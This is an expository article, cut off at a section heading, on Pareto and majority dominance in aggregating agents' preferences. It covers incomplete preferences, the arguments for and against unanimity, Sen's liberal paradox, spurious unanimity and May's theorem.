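# Pareto and majority dominance in aggregating the preferences of several agents

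## Profiles, incomparable pairs and the two definitions of dominance

Pareto dominance and majority dominance are two ways of comparing outcomes for a group. One outcome Pareto dominates another when every member of the group prefers it, and majority dominates another when more than half of the members prefer it. The outcomes can be anything the members must choose together, such as candidates for an office, tax policies or menus for a dinner. The members, called agents, may be people or software acting for them. Both relations belong to social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences or votes combine into collective ones, and to computational social choice, the branch that studies how much computation this takes.

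*mCP nets* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2004) gives the example of a host with three guests. Alice and Carol prefer fish to beef, and Bob prefers beef to fish. If the main course is fish, all three prefer white wine to red, so fish with white wine Pareto dominates fish with red. The guests disagree about fish and beef, so neither Pareto dominates the other, but fish majority dominates beef by two guests to one.

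The proposal to compare options two at a time by majority goes back to Ramon Llull in the Middle Ages, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The Marquis de Condorcet argued for it in 1785 and noticed in the same work that majority preferences can form a cycle. Pareto dominance is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he held that social scientists should ask only which of two things a person prefers, because nobody could accurately measure the pleasure a person gets from a thing.

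Both relations stay within that limit, since they depend on how many agents prefer one option to another and not on how strongly they prefer it. A guest who detests beef counts the same as a guest who slightly prefers fish. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose impossibility theorem shaped the modern theory, defended the limit because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Amartya Sen disagreed, at least for a planner who ranks states of society and may need to know how well off people are as well as what they prefer.

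### Preference relations, rankings and profiles

*Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) defines Pareto and majority dominance in a way that allows for agents who cannot compare every pair of outcomes. An agent's preference relation is a strict order over the outcomes, where α ≻ β means that the agent prefers α to β. The order is irreflexive (the agent never prefers an outcome to itself), asymmetric (if α ≻ β, then not β ≻ α) and transitive (if α ≻ β and β ≻ γ, then α ≻ γ). It need not order every pair of different outcomes, but if it does, it is called a ranking. A profile is a list of m preference relations over the same outcomes, one for each of m agents.

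Much of social choice theory assumes more than this. Arrow assumed completeness, meaning that each person can compare any two outcomes, allowing for ties, and he counted it as part of having rational preferences. *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, quotes Kelly's objection that completeness "is not an innocuous assumption", because someone may face two alternatives so unlike each other that she can't compare them. A complete ordering can also be unnecessary. A person who has to pick one of five objects, and knows that she prefers the first to the other four, doesn't need to rank those four.

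### Incomparable is not the same as indifferent

A family looking for a home can easily compare two apartments, but may struggle to compare an apartment with a house, since the house has a garden and a long commute and the apartment has neither. If the family prefers neither home to the other, they may be indifferent, meaning that they judge the two equally good and would let a coin toss decide. They may instead have reached no verdict, in which case the homes are incomparable for them.

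Pini and colleagues start from the weaker relation α ≽ β, "α is at least as good as β", which they assume is transitive. An agent prefers α to β when α ≽ β holds and β ≽ α does not. The agent is indifferent when both hold, and finds the pair incomparable when neither holds. Because ≽ is transitive, an agent that is indifferent between α and β, and between β and γ, is also indifferent between α and γ.

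Incomparability does not pass along a chain in this way, as an extension of an example from the same paper shows. A buyer wants a home that is both large and cheap. One apartment has 80 square metres and costs 100,000 euros; another has 50 square metres and costs 60,000. Each is better on one criterion, and the buyer cannot compare them. If the seller of the small apartment takes 1,000 euros off the price, the buyer prefers it to the same apartment at full price, but may still be unable to compare it with the large one. The large apartment can therefore be incomparable with the small one at both prices, even though the buyer prefers the small one at the lower price.

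The discount also tests whether the buyer was indifferent at first, since any improvement, however small, should have led an indifferent buyer to prefer the improved option. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with a case from Joseph Raz, in which a person thinks neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist is better than the other, and still doesn't think the legal career is better when it is slightly improved. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

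The test is not conclusive, because it relies on transitivity. A standard example against transitive indifference has a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and calls them equally good, but she prefers the cup with no sugar to the cup with 999 grains. If a small improvement doesn't change such a person's judgement, the reason may be that she cannot taste it rather than that her preferences are incomplete. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derived the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incomplete preferences.

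Philosophers also disagree about what the test detects when it works. Some think that one option is better or the two are equal, but that we don't know which. Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in words like "better". Ruth Chang holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The dispute matters less for collecting preferences, because on any of these views the agent may have neither a preference nor a judgment of equality to report.

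Whether people's choices fit this account is an empirical question. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) argued that we can sometimes tell indifference from indecision by looking at a person's choices, contrary to many economists' belief that the preferences revealed by choice must be complete. Their reasoning resembles the discount test. A buyer who was indifferent between the two apartments should stop choosing the large one once the small one gets cheaper, while a buyer who could not compare them may go on choosing it.

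*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment on choices without risk, in which subjects could select several alternatives from each menu. For nearly 60% of the subjects, one of three models of stable preference explained their choices well. Models with incomplete preferences gave the best account of 22% of all subjects, and these subjects' preferences typically distinguished indifference from indecision. Indifference was also common, accounting for up to 19% of all comparisons on average. These figures are rough because about 40% of the subjects fitted none of the models well, but incomplete preferences are still too common to assume away.

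A strict order ≻ alone does not distinguish indifference from incomparability, because both leave the pair unordered. Lukasiewicz and Malizia treat every unordered pair as incomparable. They can do so because they study CP-nets, which are compact descriptions of preferences over combinations of features, and standard CP-nets do not allow indifference between different outcomes. Rossi and colleagues had earlier put indifferent agents in a separate group and left them out of the majority count. Lukasiewicz and Malizia's simpler convention is enough to state the two definitions.

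### Counting the agents

Take a profile of m agents and two different outcomes, α and β. Each agent belongs to exactly one of three sets:

- S(β), the agents who prefer β to α;
- S(α), the agents who prefer α to β;
- S(⋈), the agents who find α and β incomparable.

Write |S| for the number of agents in a set S. The three numbers add up to m. The definitions are then:

- β **Pareto dominates** α when |S(β)| = m.
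- β **majority dominates** α when |S(β)| > |S(α)| + |S(⋈)|.

The right-hand side of the second condition counts the m − |S(β)| agents outside S(β), so the condition is equivalent to |S(β)| > m/2. For example, two agents out of three are enough, as are three out of four or six out of ten.

This threshold is a share of the whole group, including agents who cannot compare the two alternatives. Suppose that, of ten agents, five prefer β to α, one prefers α to β and four cannot compare them. Then β does not majority dominate α, because five is not more than one plus four. An agent who cannot compare the pair counts against dominance in both directions, whereas a rule that counted only supporters against opponents would put β ahead.

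Neither relation can hold in both directions between the same two alternatives. If more than half of the agents prefer β to α, fewer than half can prefer α to β. Pareto dominance is also transitive, because each agent's preferences are. If everyone prefers α to β and β to γ, then everyone prefers α to γ. Pareto dominance is therefore itself a preference relation, belonging to the group. Majority dominance may not be transitive, because majority comparisons can form a cycle.

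An outcome is optimal if no other outcome dominates it, and optimum if it dominates every other outcome. Both terms have a Pareto and a majority version. There can be many optimal outcomes but at most one optimum, because two optimum outcomes would have to dominate each other. When every agent has a ranking, the majority optimum is the Condorcet winner, the outcome that beats every other in a pairwise majority comparison.

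Authors use these terms differently. Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, calls an alternative "maximal" when it is not judged worse than any other, and "optimal" when it is at least as good as every other. His maximal alternative corresponds to an optimal outcome in the sense above, and his optimal alternative is close to an optimum, except that he allows ties.

If there are finitely many outcomes, at least one is Pareto optimal. To find one, we can start at any outcome and keep moving to one that Pareto dominates the current outcome, as long as one exists. Pareto dominance is transitive and asymmetric, so we can never return to an earlier outcome. The moves must therefore end, and they end at an outcome that nothing dominates. Rossi and colleagues concluded that majority optimal outcomes also always exist, because two outcomes cannot majority dominate each other. This was a mistake, since asymmetry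 rules out cycles of two outcomes but not cycles of three.

### A profile of three agents

Suppose three friends who mean to share a home have narrowed the search to two apartments, a and b, and a house, c. Their preferences are:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c.
- Agent 2: a ≻ b and a ≻ c, with b and c incomparable.
- Agent 3: b ≻ a ≻ c.

Agents 1 and 3 have rankings. Agent 2 has a favourite and no view on the other two. The counts for the three pairs are these:

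| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Find them incomparable | Pareto dominance | Majority dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 (agents 1 and 2) | 1 (agent 3) | 0 | neither way | a over b |
| a and c | 3 (everyone) | 0 | 0 | a over c | a over c |
| b and c | 2 (agents 1 and 3) | 0 | 1 (agent 2) | neither way | b over c |

Every agent prefers a to c, so a Pareto dominates c. This is the only case of Pareto dominance in the profile. Agent 3 prefers b to a, so a does not Pareto dominate b. No agent prefers c to b, but b does not Pareto dominate c, because the definition requires every agent to prefer b and agent 2 has no preference between the two. The other two agents prefer b to c, which is enough for b to majority dominate c.

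No outcome Pareto dominates a or b, so both are Pareto optimal, while c is not. There is no Pareto optimum, because the only candidate is a, and a does not Pareto dominate b. Under majority dominance, a beats both b and c, so it is the majority optimum and the only majority optimal outcome.

Agent 2 might later form a preference between b and c. If she came to prefer b, then b would Pareto dominate c. If she came to prefer c, there would be no Pareto dominance between them, just as now. In both cases b would still majority dominate c, since agents 1 and 3 are a majority without her. In any profile, if agents only add preferences between alternatives they had left incomparable and keep the preferences they already have, new cases of dominance may appear, but no existing case of either kind can disappear.

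### From Pareto dominance to majority dominance

In the table, a both Pareto dominates and majority dominates c. Pareto dominance always implies majority dominance. If all m agents prefer β to α, the sets S(α) and S(⋈) are empty, and m is greater than zero, so β majority dominates α. Rossi and colleagues proved the same for their version, which allows indifferent agents. Majority dominance does not imply Pareto dominance, as b and c show. The two relations can differ only when there are at least three agents, because in a group of two, more than half means both agents.

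It follows that every majority optimal outcome is Pareto optimal. Suppose α is not Pareto optimal. Then some β Pareto dominates it and therefore majority dominates it, so α is not majority optimal. The converse fails again, because b is Pareto optimal but a majority prefers a to b. Similarly, in Lukasiewicz and Malizia's dinner example, no other menu Pareto dominates meat with white wine, but two of the three guests prefer meat with red.

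For optimum outcomes the implication is reversed. A Pareto optimum, if one exists, is always the majority optimum too, but a majority optimum such as outcome a may not be a Pareto optimum. This is because majority dominance includes every comparison in Pareto dominance and usually some more. Each added comparison can make one outcome no longer optimal and can help another dominate all the rest.

The three friends have several options when two of them disagree with the third, as they do about a and b. They could require unanimity and leave everything else unordered, which Pini and colleagues describe as the Pareto rule. The group would then rank a above c and take no position on the other two pairs. They could instead let majorities decide, which puts a over b and b over c. Or they could require a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, whatever the members' preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia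 of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists this requirement among Arrow's conditions as Social Ordering, alongside a separate condition that the ranking respect unanimous preferences. In this profile the majority comparisons give a complete ranking, so anyone who wants one can adopt them. If agent 2 moved out, the remaining two would disagree about a and b, and neither kind of dominance would hold between those apartments. Anyone who still wanted a complete ranking would have to declare a tie or find another reason to put one of them first.

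## The case for requiring everyone's agreement

Requiring unanimity would leave the three friends with some pairs of apartments unordered, and its defenders see nothing wrong with that. They hold that when members disagree about apartments a and b, the group has no common preference between the two, and that ranking a first on the group's behalf means siding with agents 1 and 2 against agent 3.

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell built a theory of taxation on this idea in 1896. He wanted taxes to be as fair as voluntary exchange, in which nobody pays more for a thing than they think it is worth. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas 2023) describes his proposal that parliament vote on each public project together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve the package only if all parties agreed. Suppose a bridge costs 90 and three districts value it at 70, 30 and 20. If each district pays 30, the third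 one loses 10 and votes no. If they pay 50, 25 and 15, all three gain and the package passes. If the bridge cost 150, it could not pass, because no division of the cost would leave every district better off. Wicksell thought failure to find an acceptable division was the only possible proof that a project was not worth its cost.

He did not expect the rule to shrink government. He believed that much of the opposition to useful public services came from people who feared being charged more than they had agreed to pay, and that it would fade once the rule prevented this.

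The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued for the same principle in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their argument centres on external costs, which other people's decisions impose on someone without compensation. Economists had mostly looked for such costs in private behaviour, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' houses. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that voting produces them too. Suppose several owners drill into one oil pool and set quotas by majority vote. The owner with the most modern equipment may lose the vote and have to accept a limit that suits the others. Only a unanimity rule entirely removes the risk of such losses for every member.

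Requiring unanimity also avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss, a comparison many economists thought impossible. Buchanan and Tullock argued that an economist has to make this comparison to say that a change benefits the group although it harms a minority. If everyone gains, the weighted total of their welfare rises, whatever scale we use for each person's welfare and whatever positive weight we give each person. So although Pareto and majority dominance both ignore how strongly people feel, the omission matters more when some members lose.

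Economists who accept only this test can withhold a collective verdict on a change that fails it rather than condemn it, just as the friends have no collective verdict on a and b.

In computer science, Rossi and colleagues took up the same idea for software agents that vote on combinations of features. They called the Pareto version a semantics of "consensus", and noted that voting methods suit agents who want privacy, because a coordinator may not need to know everyone's full preferences and may only have to ask whether anyone votes against an outcome. Of the five ways of combining preferences that they compared, the Pareto version was the only one that met all their fairness conditions, which they adapted from Arrow's, but it also ordered the fewest pairs of outcomes.

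### The weak and strong Pareto principles

An agent who is indifferent raises no objection, but does not support the change either. When all agents have complete orders, possibly with ties, there are two standard ways to treat such an agent:

- **The weak Pareto principle:** if every agent strictly prefers β to α, the group prefers β to α.
- **The strong Pareto principle:** if every agent finds β at least as good as α, and at least one strictly prefers β, the group prefers β to α.

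The strong and weak principles are named for how much they constrain the group's preference. The strong principle applies to more pairs, so anyone who accepts it must also accept the weak one. Mongin's strong version, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), also requires the group to be indifferent whenever every member is.

Suppose two apartments are alike except that one has a bicycle shed. Two of the friends cycle and prefer the apartment with the shed, while the third doesn't care. The weak principle leaves the pair unordered, and the strong principle puts the apartment with the shed first. The strong principle seems to fit the idea of consent better, since nobody has a reason to object. Rossi and colleagues likewise let indifferent agents go along with the others. The definition of Pareto dominance in the previous section corresponds to the weak principle.

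Authors sometimes state the strong Pareto principle with "not worse" instead of "at least as good". The two wordings are equivalent when preferences are complete, but Hedden shows in *Parity and Pareto* that "not worse" produces cycles when people find some options incomparable.

The strong version of Pareto dominance is transitive, like the strict one, but the proof takes one more step. Suppose α strongly dominates β, and β strongly dominates γ. Every agent then finds α at least as good as β and β at least as good as γ, so every agent finds α at least as good as γ. At least one agent strictly prefers α to β. If she found γ at least as good as α, she would also find β at least as good as α, because she finds β at least as good as γ. That contradicts her strict preference, so she strictly prefers α to γ, and α strongly dominates γ.

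A finite set therefore always contains a Pareto optimal outcome under the strong version too. Counting provides a second proof and a way to find such an outcome. For each outcome, count how many others each agent strictly prefers to it, and add up the counts over all agents. Let α be an outcome with the smallest total, and suppose some β strongly dominates it. Each agent strictly prefers to α every outcome she strictly prefers to β, so her count for β is no higher than her count for α. At least one agent strictly prefers β to α, and her count for β is lower because β is included in her count for α but not in her count for β. The total for β is then smaller than the total for α, which contradicts the choice of α.

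For the three friends, the totals are 1 for a, 2 for b and 5 for the house, so the count selects a, even though b is also Pareto optimal.

### How little a large group can agree on

The price of unanimity is that it leaves many pairs unordered, and a simple model shows how fast the price rises with the size of the group. Suppose each of m agents has a ranking, and that the rankings are independent and random, with all orders equally likely. For a given pair of outcomes, each agent prefers β to α with probability 1/2. All m agents prefer β with probability (1/2)^m, and all prefer α with the same probability. The chance that one outcome Pareto dominates the other is therefore

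2 × (1/2)^m = 2^(1−m).

Pareto dominance orders a pair of options only when all agents agree on it. If the agents' rankings are random and independent, the chance of this for a given pair is 25% with three agents and about 0.2% with ten. Majority dominance orders every pair when the number of agents is odd and their rankings have no ties.

We can also calculate the expected number of Pareto optimal outcomes. With two agents and n outcomes, we list the outcomes from the first agent's best to her worst. Only the k − 1 outcomes earlier in the list can dominate the one in position k, so that outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when the second agent prefers it to all of them. This has probability 1/k, since each of the first k outcomes is equally likely to be the second agent's favourite among them. The expected number is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For ten outcomes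 this is about 2.9.

Each additional agent requires one more round of the same reasoning. With three agents, the outcome in position k of the first agent's list is Pareto optimal exactly when no outcome above it is better for both of the other agents. Those two agents have on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k Pareto optimal outcomes among the first k, and each of the k is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability that the outcome in position k is Pareto optimal is that sum divided by k. Adding these probabilities for k from 1 to 10 gives an average of about 5.1 Pareto optimal outcomes.

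| Agents | Chance that a given pair is ordered | Expected number of Pareto optimal outcomes among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9.9 |

With ten agents, the Pareto test usually eliminates nothing. But real preferences are rarely independent, and dependence changes the numbers a good deal. Guests who share a taste for white wine with fish will agree far more often than the model predicts. Two agents with exactly opposite rankings, such as a buyer and a seller who care only about the price, will never agree on which of two prices is better, so every price is Pareto optimal for them. The model still shows that a group can't count on unanimity to narrow its options unless its members' preferences have something in common.

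### Who benefits when nobody can agree

Suppose ten agents with random rankings currently have one of ten possible outcomes and will change it only by unanimous consent. By the same calculation, the chance that no alternative Pareto dominates the current outcome is about 99%. The group will therefore almost always keep that outcome, even if nine of the ten members would like to change it.

The political scientist Douglas Rae made this objection central to his criticism of unanimity. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), he argued that a government that does nothing has also chosen a policy, and that people can suffer from it just as they can from a new law. Unanimity protects people against new policies, but it lets anyone who profits from the present arrangement block changes that would help those it harms. In Rae's example, the rule entitles someone to keep a twenty-seventh fur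 coat rather than give it up to feed another person's sick child.

The objection that Pareto dominance favors the status quo applies only to one way of using it. The definition does not mention the status quo, and when neither of two outcomes dominates the other, it gives no reason to keep the one already in place. The bias arises when a group treats the lack of a collective preference as a decision to keep the status quo. But a group that has to act needs some way to handle the pairs that dominance leaves unordered, and Wicksell's rule handles them by keeping the status quo.

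Wicksell defended unanimity on the grounds that the members can bargain. A project that harms some people can still win everyone's support if those who gain compensate them, as when the district that most wanted the bridge paid the largest share. Compensation adds new outcomes to the list, and some of these may Pareto dominate the status quo even when none of the original ones did. Buchanan and Tullock applied the same reasoning to the smoking factory. If the smoke costs the neighbours more than a filter would cost the owner, there is a scheme that both sides prefer to the smoke.

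In their scheme, however, the state taxes the householders harmed by the smoke and subsidises the factory for installing the filter. The householders pay because the factory is already smoking when the bargaining starts. If the air were clean at the start, the owner would have to buy their permission to pollute it. Both bargains can be unanimous, so bargaining makes change possible under a unanimity rule, but the rule still favours whoever starts with the advantage. Wicksell saw this problem, and Thomas reports that he wanted confiscatory inheritance taxes to make the starting points more equal, though wealthy heirs would presumably have vetoed them.

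Bargaining also takes time, and one member can hold out for a larger payment. Wicksell counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice, and accepted approximate unanimity as a reasonable substitute. Buchanan and Tullock asked which rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future votes he would be on. Each additional person whose consent the rule requires lowers the risk of being outvoted but adds to the time and effort needed to reach a decision, and for many matters the best balance is well short of unanimity. The members might therefore agree unanimously to decide some things by majority. Buchanan and Tullock still regarded majority rule as only one expedient among many.

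This compromise is sensible, but it gives up unanimity for most everyday decisions, where never overruling anyone was appealing. It also brings back the status quo problem in the choice of a constitution, which the members must agree on first. Buchanan and Tullock conceded in a note that sharply different preferences could prevent agreement. The foreword in Econlib's edition of *The Calculus of Consent* calls the early reviewers' charge of conservatism shortsighted because the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority voting, but that influence doesn't answer the objection to the rule.

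The philosopher Allan Gibbard made a related complaint, quoted in Duddy and Piggins's *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (2016), that when everyone has a veto, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy". In a group of a thousand, one dissenter has the same effect on the collective relation as five hundred. Duddy and Piggins suggest treating the collective preference as a matter of degree, so that if 999 of the thousand members prefer β, the statement that the group prefers β is true to degree 0.999. This keeps information that is lost under a simple veto. The group must still decide what degree is enough to act on, which amounts to choosing a voting threshold.

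Rules that require everyone's agreement have attracted attention, even though they give each agent a veto, because they satisfy most of Arrow's conditions. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark (1984) derived the strong Pareto rule from a set of axioms, a result that bears on the question of completeness.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) began with the familiar complaint that majority decisions are illiberal because a majority can interfere in matters that should be a person's own business. He found that the weak Pareto principle can also conflict with personal liberty, even though it applies only to pairs that everyone orders in the same way, where relying on unanimity looks safest.

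His example concerns a single copy of a scandalous book, *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and two people. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells it with the names Prude and Lewd. There are three outcomes: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or no one does. Their preferences are:

- Prude: no one reads ≻ Prude reads ≻ Lewd reads.
- Lewd: Prude reads ≻ Lewd reads ≻ no one reads.

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather endure it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would prefer that Prude had to read it.

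Now suppose that each person may decide whether he himself reads a book. Prude decides between "Prude reads" and "no one reads", so the group must put "no one reads" first. Lewd decides between "Lewd reads" and "no one reads", so the group must put "Lewd reads" first. By transitivity, "Lewd reads" is then better than "Prude reads". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the weak Pareto principle demands the reverse. The collective preference runs in a circle:

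Lewd reads ≻ no one reads ≻ Prude reads ≻ Lewd reads.

Sen's theorem generalises the example. If people may have any preferences, every method of forming a collective preference that satisfies both the weak Pareto principle and a minimal condition of liberty produces such cycles for some combinations of preferences. The liberty condition requires only that at least two people each have one pair of outcomes on which their own preference determines the group's.

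*The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) reviews the debates that Sen's result prompted in 1971 and 1996. Buchanan took part in the second. Given the case for unanimity in the *Calculus*, one natural reply to Sen is that Prude and Lewd should trade rights. If Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to, each gets an outcome he prefers. Liberty and unanimity would be compatible as long as people may make such trades.

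Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people may waive a right when using it would backfire. Prude would like to insist on "no one reads" over "Prude reads". If he does, Lewd will insist on reading the book himself, which Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right, and the cycle disappears because "no one reads" is no longer ranked above "Prude reads". This settles the two-person case, but perhaps not the general problem. According to Zamora Bonilla, who reviewed fifty years of the debate for the site Mapping Ignorance, Chung proved in 2019 that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under more sophisticated assumptions that had seemed to soften the paradox.

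Such a trade may also be hard to enforce. Someone would have to check that Prude reads the book and that Lewd doesn't borrow another copy, so a society that enforced these contracts would have to supervise people's private reading. One can instead give up the Pareto principle for preferences that are mainly about what happens to someone else. Prude's and Lewd's agreement rests on such preferences, and a liberal may reasonably refuse to count it.

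The paradox gives no reason to prefer majority rule to unanimity. Pareto dominance implies majority dominance, so majority rule also ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads" and conflicts with individual rights in the same way. However, the paradox counts against the claim that requiring everyone's agreement is enough to protect each person from the others.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

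Prude and Lewd have different reasons for the preference they share. Agents can even agree on an action because each believes the other is wrong about the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each believes his probability of winning is at least 85%.

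If each man believes he has exactly an 85% chance of winning, his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10. This is more than the 0 he would get by backing down, so both prefer to fight and the duel Pareto dominates peace. But they can't both have an 85% chance of winning. If they agreed that the first man would win with probability q, his expected utility would be 6q − 5 and the second man's would be 1 − 6q. The first would want to fight only if q were above 5/6, and the second only if it were below 1/6. Their expected utilities add up to −4 whatever q is, so no shared belief could make both of them willing to fight.

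Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity, a term they take from Mongin. They argue that society should not cite the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, but they don't argue that society should stop it. They propose to apply the Pareto principle only when all the individuals assign the same probabilities to the possible results. Earlier theorems had shown that, under the unrestricted principle, only a kind of dictatorship could combine the preferences of people with different beliefs and tastes into one consistent set. The restriction removes this difficulty. Society's utilities are then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

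Mongin wrote his own paper in 1997, well before it was published, and his objection is broader. He argued that an observer who judges what is better for society needs reasons, and that people's preferring something is not in itself a reason. The observer can adopt people's reasons if they agree, but has none to adopt if they conflict, even when everyone prefers the same thing. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, faster-growing neighbour. Some citizens want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, while the rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact.

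Mongin extended the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and dislike the second, the "sentimentalists" feel the reverse, and each group cares more about the effect it likes. So everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin denied that their agreement settles whether to build it.

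This extension is harder to accept, because ordinary trade depends on agreement between people who want different things. The same reasoning would undermine many of Wicksell's packages, in which one party votes for the bridge and another for its low share of the bill. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish between tastes and beliefs. They argue that trade based on different tastes is desirable because tastes can't be wrong, while trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is mistaken. They would count a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for every agent. The duel fails this test, but an exchange of fish for beef between people with different tastes passes it.

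Even agreement on both tastes and beliefs can mislead, as another of Mongin's examples shows. An urn contains, say, 99 black balls and 1 white one. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd, counting zero as even. Someone who drew black will answer "even", since the other person probably drew black too, and someone who drew white will answer "odd" for the same reason.

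If both answer "odd", the observer can conclude that both have drawn white, so the total is two. That is certainly even, although each person thinks the chance of an even total is only 1%. Offered a bet, both would choose "odd" for the same reason and lose. They would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this objection to the restricted principle of 2004, and adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply that principle would already know enough to pool their information.

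A defender of unanimity can appeal to consent. If two adults freely agree, for whatever reasons, to something that affects only them, perhaps nobody else has the standing to forbid it. Mongin treated this as a separate principle about democratic authority, under which a unanimous decision is legitimate because the people made it, and he did not think spurious agreement refuted that principle. This is a good reply, but it only supports letting the duellists fight. Pareto dominance ranks outcomes, so it requires the further claim that the duel is better than peace.

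A profile of preference relations can't reveal the problem, because it records which outcomes each agent prefers but not why. Detecting the problem, or applying any of the proposed restrictions, requires information about the agents' beliefs. Majority dominance has the same weakness because it uses the same profiles. If the group also included a third man who preferred peace, the two duellists would still be a majority in favour of the duel.

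## The case for letting a majority decide

The three friends disagree about apartments a and b, so if they have to sign a lease this week, they must disappoint someone. Defenders of majority rule think it should be the smaller side. They add that any other way of choosing between two outcomes favours some member or outcome, or lets members change their votes without effect.

### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved a version of this claim for two outcomes, α and β. Each agent prefers β, prefers α or is indifferent. A rule turns these answers into one answer for the group, which may also be indifference. May required the rule to give exactly one answer for every profile, and he set three further conditions:

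- **Anonymity:** if agents exchange preferences with one another, the group's answer stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every agent reverses her preference, the group's answer reverses too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the group prefers β or is indifferent, and one agent then moves towards β while the others stay put, the group prefers β.

Only simple majority rule satisfies all of these conditions. It counts the agents who prefer α and those who prefer β, chooses the option that more agents prefer, and declares a tie if the counts are equal. When every agent prefers one option to the other, this is the same as majority dominance.

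The proof starts from anonymity, the condition that it doesn't matter who holds which preference. The answer can then depend only on how many agents prefer β, how many prefer α and how many are indifferent.

Suppose that as many agents prefer β to α as prefer α to β, and that the group prefers β. If every agent reverses her preference, neutrality requires the group to prefer α. But the reversal leaves all three counts unchanged, so the group must still prefer β, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a group preference for α, so equal counts produce a tie.

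Under positive responsiveness, one agent's change of preference is enough to break a tie. If two of seven agents prefer β, two prefer α and three are indifferent, the group is indifferent. If one of the three then comes to prefer β, the count is 3 to 2 and the group must prefer β. If another follows, the count is 4 to 2 and the group must still prefer β. We can build up any lead for β in this way, one agent at a time, and neutrality gives the matching result for α.

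This argument uses profiles in which some agents are indifferent. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, sketch a proof that works even if no agent is indifferent. Suppose three agents prefer β and two prefer α, yet α wins or ties. By anonymity and neutrality, β must then win or tie when two agents prefer β and three prefer α. But if one supporter of β in the original profile switches to α, the result is also two agents for β and three for α, and positive responsiveness makes α the only winner. This is a contradiction, so β must be the only winner in the original profile.

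Hansen's (2009) slides give rules that each fail just one of May's conditions. If one agent's vote counts twice, the rule is not anonymous. If α wins unless β has at least twice as many votes, the rule is not neutral. A rule that follows unanimous votes and calls everything else a tie is anonymous and neutral, but it is not positively responsive, because one agent's change of mind usually doesn't affect the result.

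Over two outcomes, then, the unanimity rule and majority rule differ only on positive responsiveness. How convincing that condition is depends on what a tie means. If the group judges the two outcomes equally good, one more vote for β should break the tie, just as a small discount should sway an indifferent buyer. A defender of unanimity would answer that a divided group has no collective judgment, and that one more vote doesn't create one. May's framework doesn't distinguish between having no collective judgment and judging the outcomes equally good.

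Anonymity also requires more than giving every voter the same role. Suppose nine members sit in three committees of three, each committee votes by majority, and the majority of committees decides. Every member has the same role, but four members can win if they sit two and two in two committees, and swapping the preferences of members in different committees can change the result. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers, Josyula and colleagues, 2021) shows that a weaker symmetry condition allows many rules that still treat voters equally. Under some of these rules, the share of voters needed to win can shrink toward zero as the population grows, though the number needed is never below about the square root of the population. Equal roles alone therefore don't lead to majority rule, and May's theorem needs the further idea that only the number of voters on each side should count.

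### From two outcomes to many

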